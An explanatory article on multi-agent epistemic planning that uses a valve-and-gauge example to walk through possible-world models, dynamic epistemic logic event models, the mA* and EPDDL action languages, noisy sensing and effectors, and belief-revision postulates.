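# Epistemic planning for several agents with noisy sensors and effectors

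## The planning problem and the terms it needs

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Epistemic planning is the part of automated planning that deals with what agents know and believe, so the desired situation can include states of mind. In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2017) gives the example of a father who wants his daughter's birthday present at home and wrapped, but doesn't want her to know that he has it. If she is at home, he should therefore wrap the present at the post office.

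### What an ordinary planner does

In classical planning, the simplest kind, a fluent is a fact about the world that actions can change, and a state is the set of fluents that hold. An action has a precondition, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. A planning task consists of an initial state, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. A plan is a finite sequence of those actions in which each action's precondition holds when it is performed and the goal holds at the end.

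The practical difficulty is the size of the state space. If the father has n parcels to fetch, each either at the post office or at home, there are at least 2^n states, but the descriptions of going, picking up and wrapping stay the same length. So planners work from these descriptions and build as little of the state space as they can. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) list the usual restrictions: the problem is finite, the planner sees everything, each action has one possible outcome, and nothing changes by itself.

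A small example breaks the second restriction. Anne and Bob tend a valve, which may be open or closed. Anne can read a gauge that shows the valve's position, and she can turn the valve, which leaves it closed whatever its position was. The goal is that the valve is closed, Anne is sure of it, and Bob believes that she is sure. We assume for now that the gauge is always right and that turning the valve always works. At the start, the valve is open and neither of them has looked.

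A classical planner with the single fluent *open* returns the plan "turn", which achieves the first part of the goal. It cannot represent the other two parts. If the valve had been closed from the start, the planner would have returned the empty plan, and Anne would not have known whether the valve was closed.

A builder could handle this by adding a fluent, "Anne is sure", but would then have to work out by hand how every action affects it. They would have to do the same for "Bob believes Anne is sure", for what Anne believes about Bob's belief, and so on, with no natural limit to the nesting.

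A better first repair is the belief state, the set of all states that an agent considers possible. Anne's contains two, one with the valve open and one with it closed. Turning the valve maps both to the same state, so only one is left and she is sure. (With a valve that always obeys she never needs the gauge. It becomes useful once turning can fail without her noticing.)

A belief state, the set of states Anne considers possible, can represent two of the goal's three parts. Whether she achieves the third depends on whether Bob saw her turn the valve. Her action and the valve's final state are the same either way, so her belief state cannot represent the difference.

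### Worlds and links

The standard remedy goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who in 1962 interpreted knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds (*Epistemic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). A possible world is one complete way things might be, given by the fluents true in it. Each agent has an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. An epistemic state consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation for each agent, and a specification of which world is the actual one.

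*DEL-based epistemic planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the least confusing reading of a link. A link for Anne from world w to world v means that if w were the actual world, Anne would consider v possible. Links from worlds other than the actual one also matter, because they represent what other people think Anne might be thinking.

The formula Bel(i, φ) means "agent i believes φ". It is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that i's links reach from w.

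The initial state of the valve case has two worlds. The valve is open in w1, which is the actual world, and closed in w2. Anne and Bob each have links from each world to itself and to the other, for a total of eight links.

A first-order belief is a belief about the valve itself, such as Bel(Anne, ¬open), "Anne believes the valve is closed". From w1, Anne's links reach w1 and w2. The valve is open in w1, so Bel(Anne, ¬open) is false. Bel(Anne, open) is also false, because the valve is closed in w2. Anne therefore does not know whether the valve is open.

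A second-order belief is a belief about a belief. An example is Bel(Bob, ¬Bel(Anne, ¬open)), "Bob believes that Anne is not sure the valve is closed". Bob's links from w1 also reach w1 and w2, so we must check what Anne believes at each. We already know that she is not sure at w1. At w2 the valve is closed, but her links from there still reach w1, where it is open, so she is not sure there either. The formula is therefore true at w1.

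Suppose next that Bob steps out, Anne turns the valve, and Bob suspects nothing. The resulting epistemic state has a third world, u, which is now the actual one. In u the valve is closed. Anne's only link from u leads back to u. Bob's links from u lead to w1 and w2, which keep all their old links because Bob believes nothing has happened. At u the first two parts of the goal hold, but the third, Bel(Bob, Bel(Anne, ¬open)), fails.

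The worlds u and w2 contain the same fluents and differ only in their links. A planner that merged them would lose the information that determines whether the goal holds. If a planner models only one agent's knowledge, linked worlds with identical fluents are redundant and can be removed. With several agents, the number of worlds a planner needs can grow without limit, and Bolander and Andersen proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

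### Knowledge and belief

At u, Bob falsely believes that Anne is not sure. This cannot be knowledge, since nobody can know something false. When links represent knowledge, every world has a link to itself, so the agent always considers the actual world possible. If Bob had such a link at u, he would no longer hold the false belief, because he would consider a world possible where Anne is sure. Bolander and colleagues make the general argument that an agent who falsely believes φ in the actual world cannot have a link from that world to itself.

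Logicians state the usual requirements on knowledge and belief as principles, each of which corresponds to a condition on the links. The set of principles for knowledge is called S5, and the usual set for belief is called KD45.

| Principle | In words | Condition on the links | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Whoever believes "if p then q", and p, also believes q | none | yes | yes |
| T | What the agent knows is true | every world has a link to itself | yes | no |
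| D | The agent never believes both p and not-p | every world has a link to some world | yes | yes |
| 4 | Whoever believes p believes that they believe it | two links in a row imply a direct one | yes | yes |
| 5 | Whoever does not believe p believes that they do not | any two worlds reached from the same world link to each other | yes | yes |

Under S5, the links sort the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. KD45 drops only T, the axiom that whatever an agent believes is true, so a KD45 agent can be wrong about the valve or about Anne, but never about their own beliefs.

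Principle K holds in all of these models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In any epistemic state, Anne and Bob therefore believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. This may be harmless for two robots running the same reasoner, but it's a strong assumption for a person at the end of a night shift. No choice of links removes it.

Planning languages tend to leave the choice between knowledge and belief open. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 International Planning Competition, uses one operator that the reader may take as "knows" or "believes". The person who writes the task makes that choice through the links. In the valve case, "sure" means belief, so the goal is a little weaker than it looks. Its first two parts would hold even if Anne had merely assumed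 that the valve was closed, as long as it was.

### Modal depth and common knowledge

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of knowledge or belief operators nested inside one another. The formula *open* has depth 0, Bel(Anne, ¬open) has depth 1, and the whole valve goal has depth 2. A conjunction of twenty separate beliefs about the valve still has depth 1, because none of them is nested inside another.

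A statement is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The test in an epistemic state is whether the statement is true at every world reachable from the actual world by any chain of links, including chains that mix different agents' links. Common belief, the corresponding notion for belief, has the same test. In the two-world state of the valve, it is common knowledge that Anne does not know whether the valve is open, because this is true at both worlds, but at u it is false.

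Agents can sometimes reach any finite depth of shared knowledge but not common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. One general sends word of an attack at dawn, the other sends back a confirmation, and the first then confirms the confirmation. Each safe arrival adds one level of knowledge about the plan and one world to the epistemic state. The generals never gain common knowledge of the plan, because the chain of worlds always ends in one where the first general never decided to attack.

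This affects how one writes goals. If Bob is in another building and the line between him and Anne can drop, one delivered message can achieve the goal "Bob believes that Anne is sure", but no number of messages would achieve "It is common knowledge that the valve is closed".

### Not knowing, being wrong, being unsure to a degree

So far, Anne's ignorance has meant that her links reach several worlds, including the actual one. An observation then removes some of the others. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) describes planning in this case as well understood.

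False beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose Anne is certain that the valve is closed, but it is open and the gauge shows that it is open. The valve is closed in every world she considers possible, so if she eliminates the worlds that contradict the reading, none remain. An agent with no accessible worlds believes everything, including that the valve is both open and closed, which violates principle D. To recover, Anne needs a ranking of the worlds she had ruled out, so that she can fall back on the most plausible of them. The links do not contain such a ranking, but theories of belief revision supply one.

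Representing degrees of doubt also requires probabilities on the worlds. A link records that Anne considers a world possible, whether she gives it one chance in two or one in a thousand. If the gauge is a noisy sensor, wrong in a few readings out of a hundred, no reading rules out a world, so with links alone Anne could read the gauge all day and never become sure. With probabilities, "sure" can mean a degree of belief above some threshold, which makes the goal achievable again.

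### Whose view the plan starts from

An epistemic state with one marked world, which Bolander and Andersen call a global state, represents the view of an all-seeing outsider, who knows that the valve is open and what Anne and Bob know or believe about it. Anne does not have access to this view. Her local state has the same worlds and links but marks every world she considers possible, here w1 and w2. A formula is true in it only if it is true at all the marked worlds, so "the valve is open" is true in the global state but not in Anne's local state.

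The two views can give different plans. Suppose the valve is already closed, and consider only the first two parts of the goal. For the outsider, "read the gauge" is a complete plan, since the reading will show a closed valve and Anne will be sure. Anne cannot adopt it, because as far as she can tell the reading may show an open valve. "Turn the valve", however, succeeds at both of her marked worlds. A plan made from outside may thus depend on facts the agent does not know. When planning from inside, an agent with false beliefs plans for a situation that does not exist. For example, while Anne is at u with the job done, Bob's local state marks w1 and w2, and he may well go to read the gauge himself.

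Local states also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a plain belief state does not distinguish. Bolander and Andersen call them plan-time uncertainty, which carrying out the plan will resolve, and run-time uncertainty, which will remain when the agent acts. Before Anne reads the gauge, she cannot say what it will show, but she can say that she will know the valve's position afterwards. In her local state for the moment after the reading, both worlds are still marked, but her links between them are gone. "Anne knows whether the valve is open" is therefore true at both worlds, while "Anne knows that it is open" is true only at the one where the valve is open.

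Many planners fix in advance which states the agent can tell apart. Bolander objects that this leaves out what an agent learns as it acts. Suppose a present is at one of two post offices, and a father tries the wrong one and then goes home. Every physical fact is the same as it was that morning, but he now knows where the present is.

### The epistemic planning task

An epistemic planning task is defined almost exactly like a classical one. The initial state is an epistemic state, the goal is a formula that may contain beliefs nested to any depth, and the actions turn one epistemic state into another. Bolander and Andersen represented the actions with event models from dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), the logic of how events change what agents know. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2013) describes the approach as classical planning with DEL in place of propositional logic.

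Bolander and Andersen's 2011 paper gave the approach its name. They credit Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, who had independently begun planning with DEL in 2010, using only actions that change knowledge and leave the fluents as they are. They also discuss a 2002 paper by van der Hoek and Wooldridge, who searched for epistemic goals in a finite state space that had to be supplied in full. Bolander and Andersen modelled only knowledge, with S5 links throughout, so in their framework Bob could be ignorant of what Anne did while he was out but never mistaken about it. They left belief to future work and warned that a realistic version would have to account for belief revision.

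## Describing actions that agents observe differently

When Anne reads the gauge, only the epistemic state changes, and how it changes depends on whether Bob is watching. DEL represents such an action by an event model, which lists the events that may be taking place and records which of them each agent can tell apart. The logicians Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced these models in 1998.

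### Event models and product update

An event model consists of:

- a finite set of events;
- a precondition for each event, which is a formula that must be true at a world for the event to happen there;
- a postcondition for each event and each fluent, which is a formula whose truth before the event fixes the fluent's value after it;
- links between events for each agent, where a link for Bob from event e to event f means that if e happens, Bob considers it possible that f is happening.

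Preconditions and postconditions can mention beliefs as well as fluents. The modeller also marks the events that may really happen, just as they mark the actual world in an epistemic state.

The product update combines an epistemic state with an event model to give the next epistemic state. Burigana and Fabiano define it by four rules:

1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) for which e's precondition is true at w.
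2. An agent has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if the agent had a link from w to v and has one from e to f.
3. A fluent is true at (w, e) if and only if its postcondition for e was true at w.
4. The new marked worlds are the pairs of a marked world and a marked event.

Under the second rule, if Bob could not rule out world v before the action, and cannot rule out that event f is happening, then afterwards he cannot rule out that f happened in v. An agent can perform an action only if each marked world satisfies the precondition of at least one marked event.

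### Bob sees Anne read the gauge

The gauge is exact, so the reading has two possible events. *Shows-open* has the precondition *open*, and *shows-closed* has the precondition ¬*open*. Neither event moves the valve, so in both the postcondition for *open* is *open*. Anne sees the dial, so for her each event has a link only to itself. Bob sees her look but cannot see the dial, so for him each event has links to both events. The modeller marks both events, since which one occurs depends on the valve.

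The initial state has two worlds, w1 (open, the actual world) and w2 (closed). Pairing each world with each of the two events, shows-open and shows-closed, gives four candidates. Only (w1, shows-open) and (w2, shows-closed) remain, because an exact gauge cannot show "closed" at w1 or "open" at w2.

Anne had a link from w1 to w2, but she has none from *shows-open* to *shows-closed*, so she has no link between the two new worlds. Bob keeps all his links. The new state has the same number of worlds as before, but two fewer links.

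At the actual world, (w1, shows-open), Anne knows that the valve is open. Bob doesn't, since he still considers both worlds possible. But Anne knows the valve's position at each of them, so Bob knows that she knows whether the valve is open.

### Anne reads the gauge unseen

If we return to the initial state and Bob looks away, the event model needs a third event, *nothing*, with no precondition and no effect. Anne can tell all three events apart. Bob thinks nothing is happening, so his only link from each event is to *nothing*. Only the two readings are marked.

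| | *shows-open* | *shows-closed* | *nothing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (open) | survives | drops out | survives |
| w2 (closed) | drops out | survives | survives |

Four of the six pairs survive, but one of them has no bearing on the actual world. From (w1, shows-open), Anne's only link leads back to the same world, and Bob's links lead to (w1, nothing) and (w2, nothing). Those two have links only to each other and themselves. No chain of links from the actual world reaches (w2, shows-closed), so a planner can delete it without changing the truth of any formula there. Three worlds remain. (A planner working from Anne's local state must keep the fourth, because before the reading she has to allow for a closed valve.)

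At both worlds that Bob considers possible, Anne has links to a world where the valve is open and to one where it is closed. He therefore wrongly believes that she does not know the valve's position. He has no link from the actual world to itself, so the new state satisfies KD45 but no longer S5.

### Turning the valve

The same rules produce the world u from the earlier example, in which Anne turned the valve while Bob was out. The event *turn* has no precondition, and its postcondition for *open* is *false*. Pairing w1 and w2 with the events *turn* and *nothing* gives four worlds, all of which remain after the update. The valve is closed at both (w1, *turn*) and (w2, *turn*). Anne's links connect these two worlds, and Bob's links from each lead to (w1, *nothing*) and (w2, *nothing*). Because the two *turn* worlds have the same fluent values and matching links, a planner can merge them into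 the single world u.

If Bob watches, *turn* is the only event. The two resulting worlds again merge into one, where the valve is closed and each agent's only link leads back to that world. Anne is sure that the valve is closed, and Bob believes that she is sure, so turning the valve in front of Bob achieves the goal in one step.

### The types of action

A modeller must specify what an action changes and who notices it. An ontic action, such as turning the valve, changes a fluent. A sensing action, such as reading the gauge, changes no fluents. Its preconditions are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so exactly one reading can occur at each world. An announcing action also changes no fluents. If Anne tells the whole room something, the event model has one event, and the update removes every world where that event's precondition is false.

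If the precondition of an announcement is *open*, Anne can announce that the valve is open only when it is, and her hearers learn that it is open. In Burigana and Fabiano's example, the precondition is instead that the speaker believes the statement. Hearers then learn that Anne believes the valve is open, but they may not come to believe it themselves if they considered it possible that she was wrong.

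An action is public if every agent can tell all its events apart. In a semi-private action, only some agents can, and the rest know that the action is taking place but not which event it is. In a private action, the rest believe that nothing is happening. Bob noticed a semi-private reading but not a private one. If a third person is in the room, one observer can know that the action is taking place while the other believes that nothing is happening. Burigana and Fabiano call such an action quasi-private.

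### From lists of observers to event models

Writing the links by hand soon becomes impractical. If each of ten bystanders may see the dial, see only that Anne is looking at it, or see nothing, a single reading has 3^10 = 59,049 possible event models. In *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015) similarly objected that DEL's complex actions multiply the possibilities a planner must search. They proposed a language called mA+, which later became mA*.

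In mA* the modeller writes short statements close to English. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) list the three main forms in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*. For the valve, these would be "turn *causes* ¬open", "read *determines* open" and "tell *announces* open". Further statements list each action's full and partial observers, with a condition such as "if Bob is looking" where necessary. All other agents are unaware of the action.

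These lists determine the event model. An ontic action has two events: the change and *nothing*. A sensing or announcing action has three: one in which the statement is true, one in which it is false, and *nothing*. Full observers have a link from each event to itself. Partial observers also have links in both directions between the "true" and "false" events, and unaware agents have a link from every event to *nothing*. Ontic actions have no partial observers in mA*, so whoever sees Anne turn the valve also knows the effect.

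Because the lists can depend on fluents, one action can change who observes the next. In Baral and colleagues' main example, a coin lies in a locked box. Agent A wants to learn which side is up and wants B to know that she has learned it, but C must not find out. She plans to distract C and signal B to look at the box, and then to open it and peek inside. Afterwards, C still believes that nobody knows which side is up.

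This convenient method gives wrong results when agents are mistaken about who is watching. Suppose Bob watches through a window as Anne takes a sensor reading, and she believes that he is looking away. If the planner works out the observers from the facts and applies the result at every world, Bob also counts as a partial observer in the worlds Anne considers possible. After the reading she believes that he noticed, although she has no evidence of this. Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues (2024), in *Action Language mA\*, with Higher-Order Action Observability*, gave the language a new semantics that handles beliefs about observation. Baral and colleagues also excluded readings that correct a false belief, where the product update would leave the agent with no possible world.

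### EPDDL, a common input language

*Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2021) describes two approaches among existing planners. Planners based on mA*-style languages have a fixed update for each type of action, so they cannot represent, say, a listener who distrusts the speaker. Others require the modeller to write out how each action changes beliefs. This is more flexible, but modellers easily forget a nested belief or get one wrong. Each planner also had its own input language, with features the others lacked, so comparing two planners meant translating the test problems first.

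EPDDL, Burigana and Fabiano's language for describing actions that agents observe differently, is the language of the 2026 planning competition. It follows PDDL, the standard language of classical planning. In PDDL, a domain describes the available fluents and actions, and a problem gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. EPDDL adds a third part, the action-type library, which holds reusable patterns of events and links.

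These patterns belong to what Burigana and Fabiano call abstract event models. An abstract event model has links for observer types, such as "fully observant", instead of links for Anne and Bob. For each agent, it also has conditions that determine the agent's type in the current state. Exactly one of an agent's conditions must hold in each state. Burigana and Fabiano prove that, from a given state, abstract and ordinary event models can produce the same updates.

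In outline, both of Anne's readings become a single action:

```
; in the library
(:action-type gauge-reading
  :events (?o ?c ?n)
  :observability-types (Fully Partially Oblivious)
  :relations
    (Fully     (:and (?o ?o) (?c ?c) (?n ?n))
     Partially (:and (?o ?o) (?o ?c) (?c ?o) (?c ?c) (?n ?n))
     Oblivious (:and (?o ?n) (?c ?n) (?n ?n)))
  :designated (?o ?c))

; in the domain
(:event shows-open   :precondition (open))
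(:event shows-closed :precondition (not (open)))
(:event nothing)

(:action read-gauge
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :action-type (gauge-reading (shows-open) (shows-closed) (nothing))
  :observability-conditions (:and
    (?i Fully)
    (:forall (?j - agent | (/= ?i ?j))
      (?j if (looking ?j) Partially else Oblivious))))
```

If Bob is looking, he becomes a partial observer; otherwise, he is oblivious. A complete specification would also declare the fluents *open* and *looking* and the language features it requires. A planner's builder can use these features to state which part of DEL the planner can handle. The smallest part, which Burigana and Fabiano expect every planner to support, contains only public announcements.

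The problem file can list the initial worlds and links, or it can define them by formulas about what is common knowledge. The formulas are shorter, but they can describe only S5 states in which no two worlds have the same fluents. They can describe the start of the valve case but not the state after the unseen reading, where the valve is open at both (w1, shows-open) and (w1, nothing).

### A noisy reading without probabilities

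EPDDL has no probabilities, and Baral and colleagues assumed that every action is deterministic. A modeller can still describe a fallible gauge in EPDDL with alternative events. If either reading can occur whatever the valve's position, the modeller removes the preconditions from *shows-open* and *shows-closed*.

When Bob watches such a reading, all four pairs remain. Anne can tell the two readings apart but cannot tell a correct reading from a wrong one. From (w1, shows-open), her links lead to that world and to (w2, shows-open), where the valve is closed and the gauge is wrong, so she is as unsure about the valve as before. Merging the worlds that match gives back the original two-world state, so the reading has no effect. The modeller could record the reading in a separate fluent, and Bob would then know that Anne knows what the gauge showed, but neither would know more about the valve.

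What this loses is the error rate: an almost perfect gauge has the same event model as a coin toss.

The modeller can recover some of the information by assuming a limit on the number of errors. The modeller splits each reading into a correct event and a wrong event that Anne cannot tell apart, and adds a fluent *erred*, which everyone knows to be false at the start. A wrong event can happen only while *erred* is false, and it makes *erred* true. Two readings of "open" now rule out w2, because both would have to be wrong there. But a real gauge can err twice, and Anne would then be certain of something false. Probabilistic event models avoid this by assigning probabilities to the events.

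Noisy effectors can be modelled in the same way. If a valve may stick, *turn* splits into one event that closes the valve and one that leaves it as it was. If Anne cannot feel the difference, she has links between the two events, and afterwards she considers both positions possible. She could then learn the actual position from an exact gauge. The links are needed because an outcome can be unpredictable without being hidden. In one of Burigana and Fabiano's examples, the agents toss a coin to decide which block to move, and they all watch. The example has two marked events, because nobody can predict the result, but no links between them.

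### Modelling mistakes

Most mistakes in an event model produce a legal but incorrect epistemic state. The valve case shows what to look for.

| Mistake | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Writing *true* instead of *open* as the postcondition of an event that should leave the valve alone | Reading the gauge opens the valve |
| Leaving *shows-closed* out of the reading that Bob watches | w2 disappears, and Bob learns that the valve is open without seeing the dial |
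| Leaving out the precondition of *shows-open* | (w2, shows-open) survives, and Anne remains unsure after reading "open" |
| Giving a partial observer links from the readings to *nothing* | Bob considers it possible that Anne never looked, so he does not know that she knows |
| Giving Bob no links at all | Bob considers no world possible and believes everything |
| Using "the valve is unlocked" as the precondition of *turn* when Anne does not know whether it is | Anne learns that the valve is unlocked merely by turning it |

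Modellers could copy two of these errors from the EPDDL guideline itself. In one place it defines an event without effects as one whose postconditions are all *true*, although its worked examples correctly use the fluent's old value. Its sample library also links partial observers of a quasi-private announcement to the null event, but its worked example of a quasi-private action does not.

Missing links are probably the most dangerous mistake, since a planner may return a plan that achieves the goal only because the links are missing. EPDDL treats an undeclared relation as empty, so Bob would believe everything, including "Anne is sure". A simple test is to check whether Bob believes that the valve is both open and closed.

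Burigana and Fabiano's example of a private move suggests a remedy for the last mistake in the table. The move's precondition is that the agent believes the move is possible, so an agent who is unsure cannot gain knowledge just by making the move.

### How fast the state grows

Every event can pair with every world, so one update produces at most |worlds| × |events| worlds. After n actions with k events each, there are at most k^n times as many worlds as at the start.

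The preconditions determine how close a state comes to this limit. A public announcement has only one event, so it cannot add worlds. The reading that Bob watched left the number of worlds unchanged, because each world satisfied exactly one precondition. The state grows when some agents are unaware of the action, because *nothing* has no precondition and the update keeps a complete copy of the old state for them. The unseen reading produced four of its six possible pairs, and the unseen turn produced all four of its possible pairs. The noisy reading also reaches the limit every time, so ten in a row turn two worlds into 2,048.

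Those 2,048 worlds contain no more information than the first two, so merging reduces them to two again. Merging does not always help this much. Briglia and colleagues point out that the same combination of fluents can recur within a state, so the state can keep growing as the plan gets longer. The state after the unseen reading needs three worlds, although the valve has only two positions. In the coordinated attack problem, a planner cannot merge any of the worlds that the messages add.

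## Handling an observation that contradicts a belief

Suppose Bob sees that the valve is open and steps out. Anne closes it while he is away, and he comes back still certain that it is open. He then reads the gauge, which shows "closed". A person would change their mind, but under the product update Bob ends up believing every proposition.

### Where the product update breaks down

1. At the start there is one world, w, where the valve is open. Each agent's only link from w leads back to w.
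2. Anne turns the valve unseen. Pairing w with the events *turn* and *nothing* gives two worlds: u, the actual one, where the valve is closed, and v, where it is still open. From u, Anne's only link leads back to u and Bob's only link leads to v. From v, all links lead back to v.
3. Bob reads the gauge, and Anne sees the dial too. World u satisfies only the precondition of *shows-closed*, and v only that of *shows-open*, so the new worlds are (u, shows-closed) and (v, shows-open).
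4. Any link for Bob from (u, shows-closed) would have to lead to (v, shows-closed), because v was the only world he considered possible. That pair doesn't exist, so Bob has no links.

The valve goal therefore holds, so a planner would accept this plan for the wrong reason, as it would if the modeller had forgotten Bob's links. The planner could reject every state in which an agent has no links, but then it could never plan to correct someone's mistaken belief by showing them the gauge.

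As Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, point out, most approaches based on DEL have this problem.

### Ranking the worlds

Bob could recover if he had considered u unlikely rather than impossible. In a plausibility model, each agent orders the worlds they cannot rule out from most to least plausible. The agent believes what is true at the most plausible of these worlds, and knows what is true at all of them.

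Actions get an order too. Fang and Liu (2013), in *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, use a rule that Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets proposed in 2008, called action-priority update. Two worlds are comparable for an agent if the agent ranks one against the other. After the update, an agent finds (w, e) at least as plausible as (v, f) if and only if one of these holds:

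- the agent finds event e strictly more plausible than f, and w and v are comparable;
- the agent finds e and f equally plausible, and w at least as plausible as v.

New information thus takes precedence, and the old order settles the rest.

In the valve case, Bob now ranks *nothing* above *turn* instead of excluding *turn*. After Anne's unseen turn, he finds v more plausible than u, so he still believes that the valve is open but no longer knows it. Reading "closed" rules out v, leaving only u, so he now believes that the valve is closed. At u Anne turned it herself, so he also believes that she is sure, and the goal holds again, this time for the right reason.

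The order also determines which explanation Bob adopts. Suppose the valve can slip shut by itself, and Bob finds this more plausible than Anne turning it. After the same reading, he believes that it slipped and that Anne, who wouldn't have noticed, still thinks it is open, so the third part of the goal fails. A modeller therefore has to rank the possible causes of a surprising observation as well as the facts.

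### A reading that may be wrong

Until now the gauge has been exact, so it was safe to delete the worlds that contradicted its reading. If the gauge can err, deleting those worlds may remove the actual one.

Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, show how a faulty reading can cause a later, accurate reading to contradict an agent's beliefs. They use a framework that Shapiro and colleagues published in 2011. It is based on the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions and axioms specify what each action changes. Shapiro and colleagues give each situation a fixed plausibility and discard situations that disagree with a reading. In Ma and colleagues' example, an agent is in Room 1 of two rooms, with both lights off. It considers two situations possible. In the more plausible one, it is in Room 2 with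 both lights on; the other is correct. The agent's light sensor wrongly reads "on", so the agent discards the correct situation. It then gets an accurate reading of "Room 1", which contradicts the only situation left.

Ma and colleagues discard nothing. Each situation has a rank, a whole number where 0 means most plausible, and the agent believes what holds at every situation of rank 0. Let m be the highest rank at the start. After a reading:

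- situations that match it have their ranks lowered by the same amount, so that the best of them reaches 0;
- situations that don't match it have m + 1 added to their ranks.

Other actions leave the ranks alone. If Bob starts with "open" at 0 and "closed" at 1, then m is 1, and a reading of "closed" moves "closed" to 0 and "open" to 2. He changes his mind, but a later reading can change it back. (Ma and colleagues' worked example adds 1 for a mismatch where their own axiom gives 2, but the resulting beliefs are the same.)

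Their guarantees require that some routine of actions would identify the actual situation if all its readings were accurate. If only finitely many readings are ever wrong, the agent's beliefs are correct from some point on. If the probability of an accurate reading is close to 1, the share of the time they are correct approaches 1. Otherwise, the long-run share is at least the product of the probabilities that each reading in the routine is accurate. The two-room routine has three readings, so with 90 per cent accuracy the bound is 0.9³, or about 0.73. When all readings are accurate, the agent believes everything it would believe in Shapiro and colleagues' framework.

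Reading the gauge more often does not raise this bound. Ma and colleagues also prove that the agent always believes the latest reading. If the gauge is right 80 per cent of the time, Bob will therefore be right about a stationary valve 80 per cent of the time, however many readings he takes.

Rankings can also cover noisy effectors. In *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2006) rank both the states and the actions that may have occurred, so they can represent failed actions. In one of Fang and Liu's examples, an agent aims for one button but may hit either of its two neighbours instead. The agent finds the three outcomes equally plausible, so afterwards it knows only that one of the three buttons is on.

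### Several agents and the postulates of revision

Ma and colleagues assume a single agent, whereas Fang and Liu give each agent a separate order on actions, so the same event can look different to each agent. For example, when Bob reads a noisy gauge, he finds a correct reading more plausible than a wrong one, while Anne, who cannot see its dial, finds all outcomes equally plausible.

An example with squirrels on a grid illustrates this. One squirrel smells three acorns where there are two, picks one up, and wrongly believes that two remain. Its neighbours see it pick up the acorn and have common knowledge that it has some belief about the number left. It then moves away and drops the acorn out of their sight, and they still believe it is holding one. Later it returns, smells one acorn, and corrects its count.

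Logicians judge such methods by postulates. The best known are the eight AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Success requires the agent to believe the new information. Vacuity requires that if the information doesn't contradict the agent's beliefs, the agent keeps them all and draws the consequences. Consistency requires that consistent information leaves the agent with consistent beliefs. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates, DP1 to DP4, for successive revisions.

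For a single agent's beliefs about the world, Fang and Liu's method violates the Success postulate, because an agent who *knows* that the valve is open ignores a reading of "closed". Three other postulates fail for the same reason. All four hold when the agent doesn't know that the observation is false. This seems an acceptable drawback, since otherwise a noisy gauge could overturn knowledge.

Michael Thielscher and Tran Cao Son, in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, adapt the postulates to the case that planners face, where a single epistemic state contains everyone's beliefs. They add a requirement that when one agent revises a belief, no other agent's beliefs become inconsistent. They then test three ways for an agent to come to believe a fact:

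- *Full meet* eliminates worlds if the fact is compatible with the agent's beliefs. Otherwise it starts again from a state in which nobody believes anything about the world, and adds the fact.
- *Eliminate or overwrite* also eliminates worlds if it can. Otherwise it changes the fact in every world the agent considers possible.
- *Always overwrite* changes the fact in all those worlds in either case.

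| Postulate | In words | Fang and Liu, one agent | Full meet | Eliminate or overwrite | Always overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGM | The eight for a single revision | six, and two with a proviso | yes | yes | yes, by the theorem |
| DP1 | Learning something weaker first makes no difference | with a proviso | yes | in some cases | yes |
| DP2 | Learning something first that the second report contradicts makes no difference | with a proviso | no | in some cases | yes |
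| DP3 | If the second report alone would support the first, the agent still believes the first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DP4 | If the second report alone would not refute the first, the agent does not come to disbelieve the first | yes | yes | if the agent's beliefs were consistent | yes |
| Independence | As DP4, but the agent still believes the first report | not tested | no | if the agent's beliefs were consistent | yes |

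These results guarantee less than they seem to. Full meet revision satisfies every AGM postulate, but under it, when Bob reads "closed" and corrects his belief, Anne forgets the position of the valve she has just turned.

The theorem about always overwriting also seems to be wrong as stated. Suppose Bob believes that a pump is running if and only if a valve is open, but doesn't know whether the valve is open. He then reads "closed". Vacuity requires him to conclude that the pump is off. Overwriting sets the valve to closed in both of his worlds but leaves the pump running in one, so he doesn't conclude this.

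Thielscher and Son acknowledge that the postulates cover only beliefs about the world. In the original valve case, always overwriting closes the valve in v, where Anne had not touched it. Bob then believes that the valve is closed and that Anne believes it is open. The same definitions also imply that he believes he still believes it is open. No postulate in the table excludes these beliefs, so anyone judging a planner should also test what agents believe about one another after a correction.

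### Recording who is mistaken

Engesser and colleagues do without a ranking. For each agent and fact they record whether the agent has a true belief about the fact and whether it is a "mere belief", meaning one that falls short of knowledge. Bob has a true belief about the valve if its position is the same in the actual world and in all worlds his beliefs allow. He has a mere belief if it is the same in all worlds his beliefs allow, but not in all worlds his knowledge allows. Together, the two entries distinguish four attitudes:

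| | Not a mere belief | Mere belief |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | observes the fact | lucky belief |
| No true belief | no belief | false belief |

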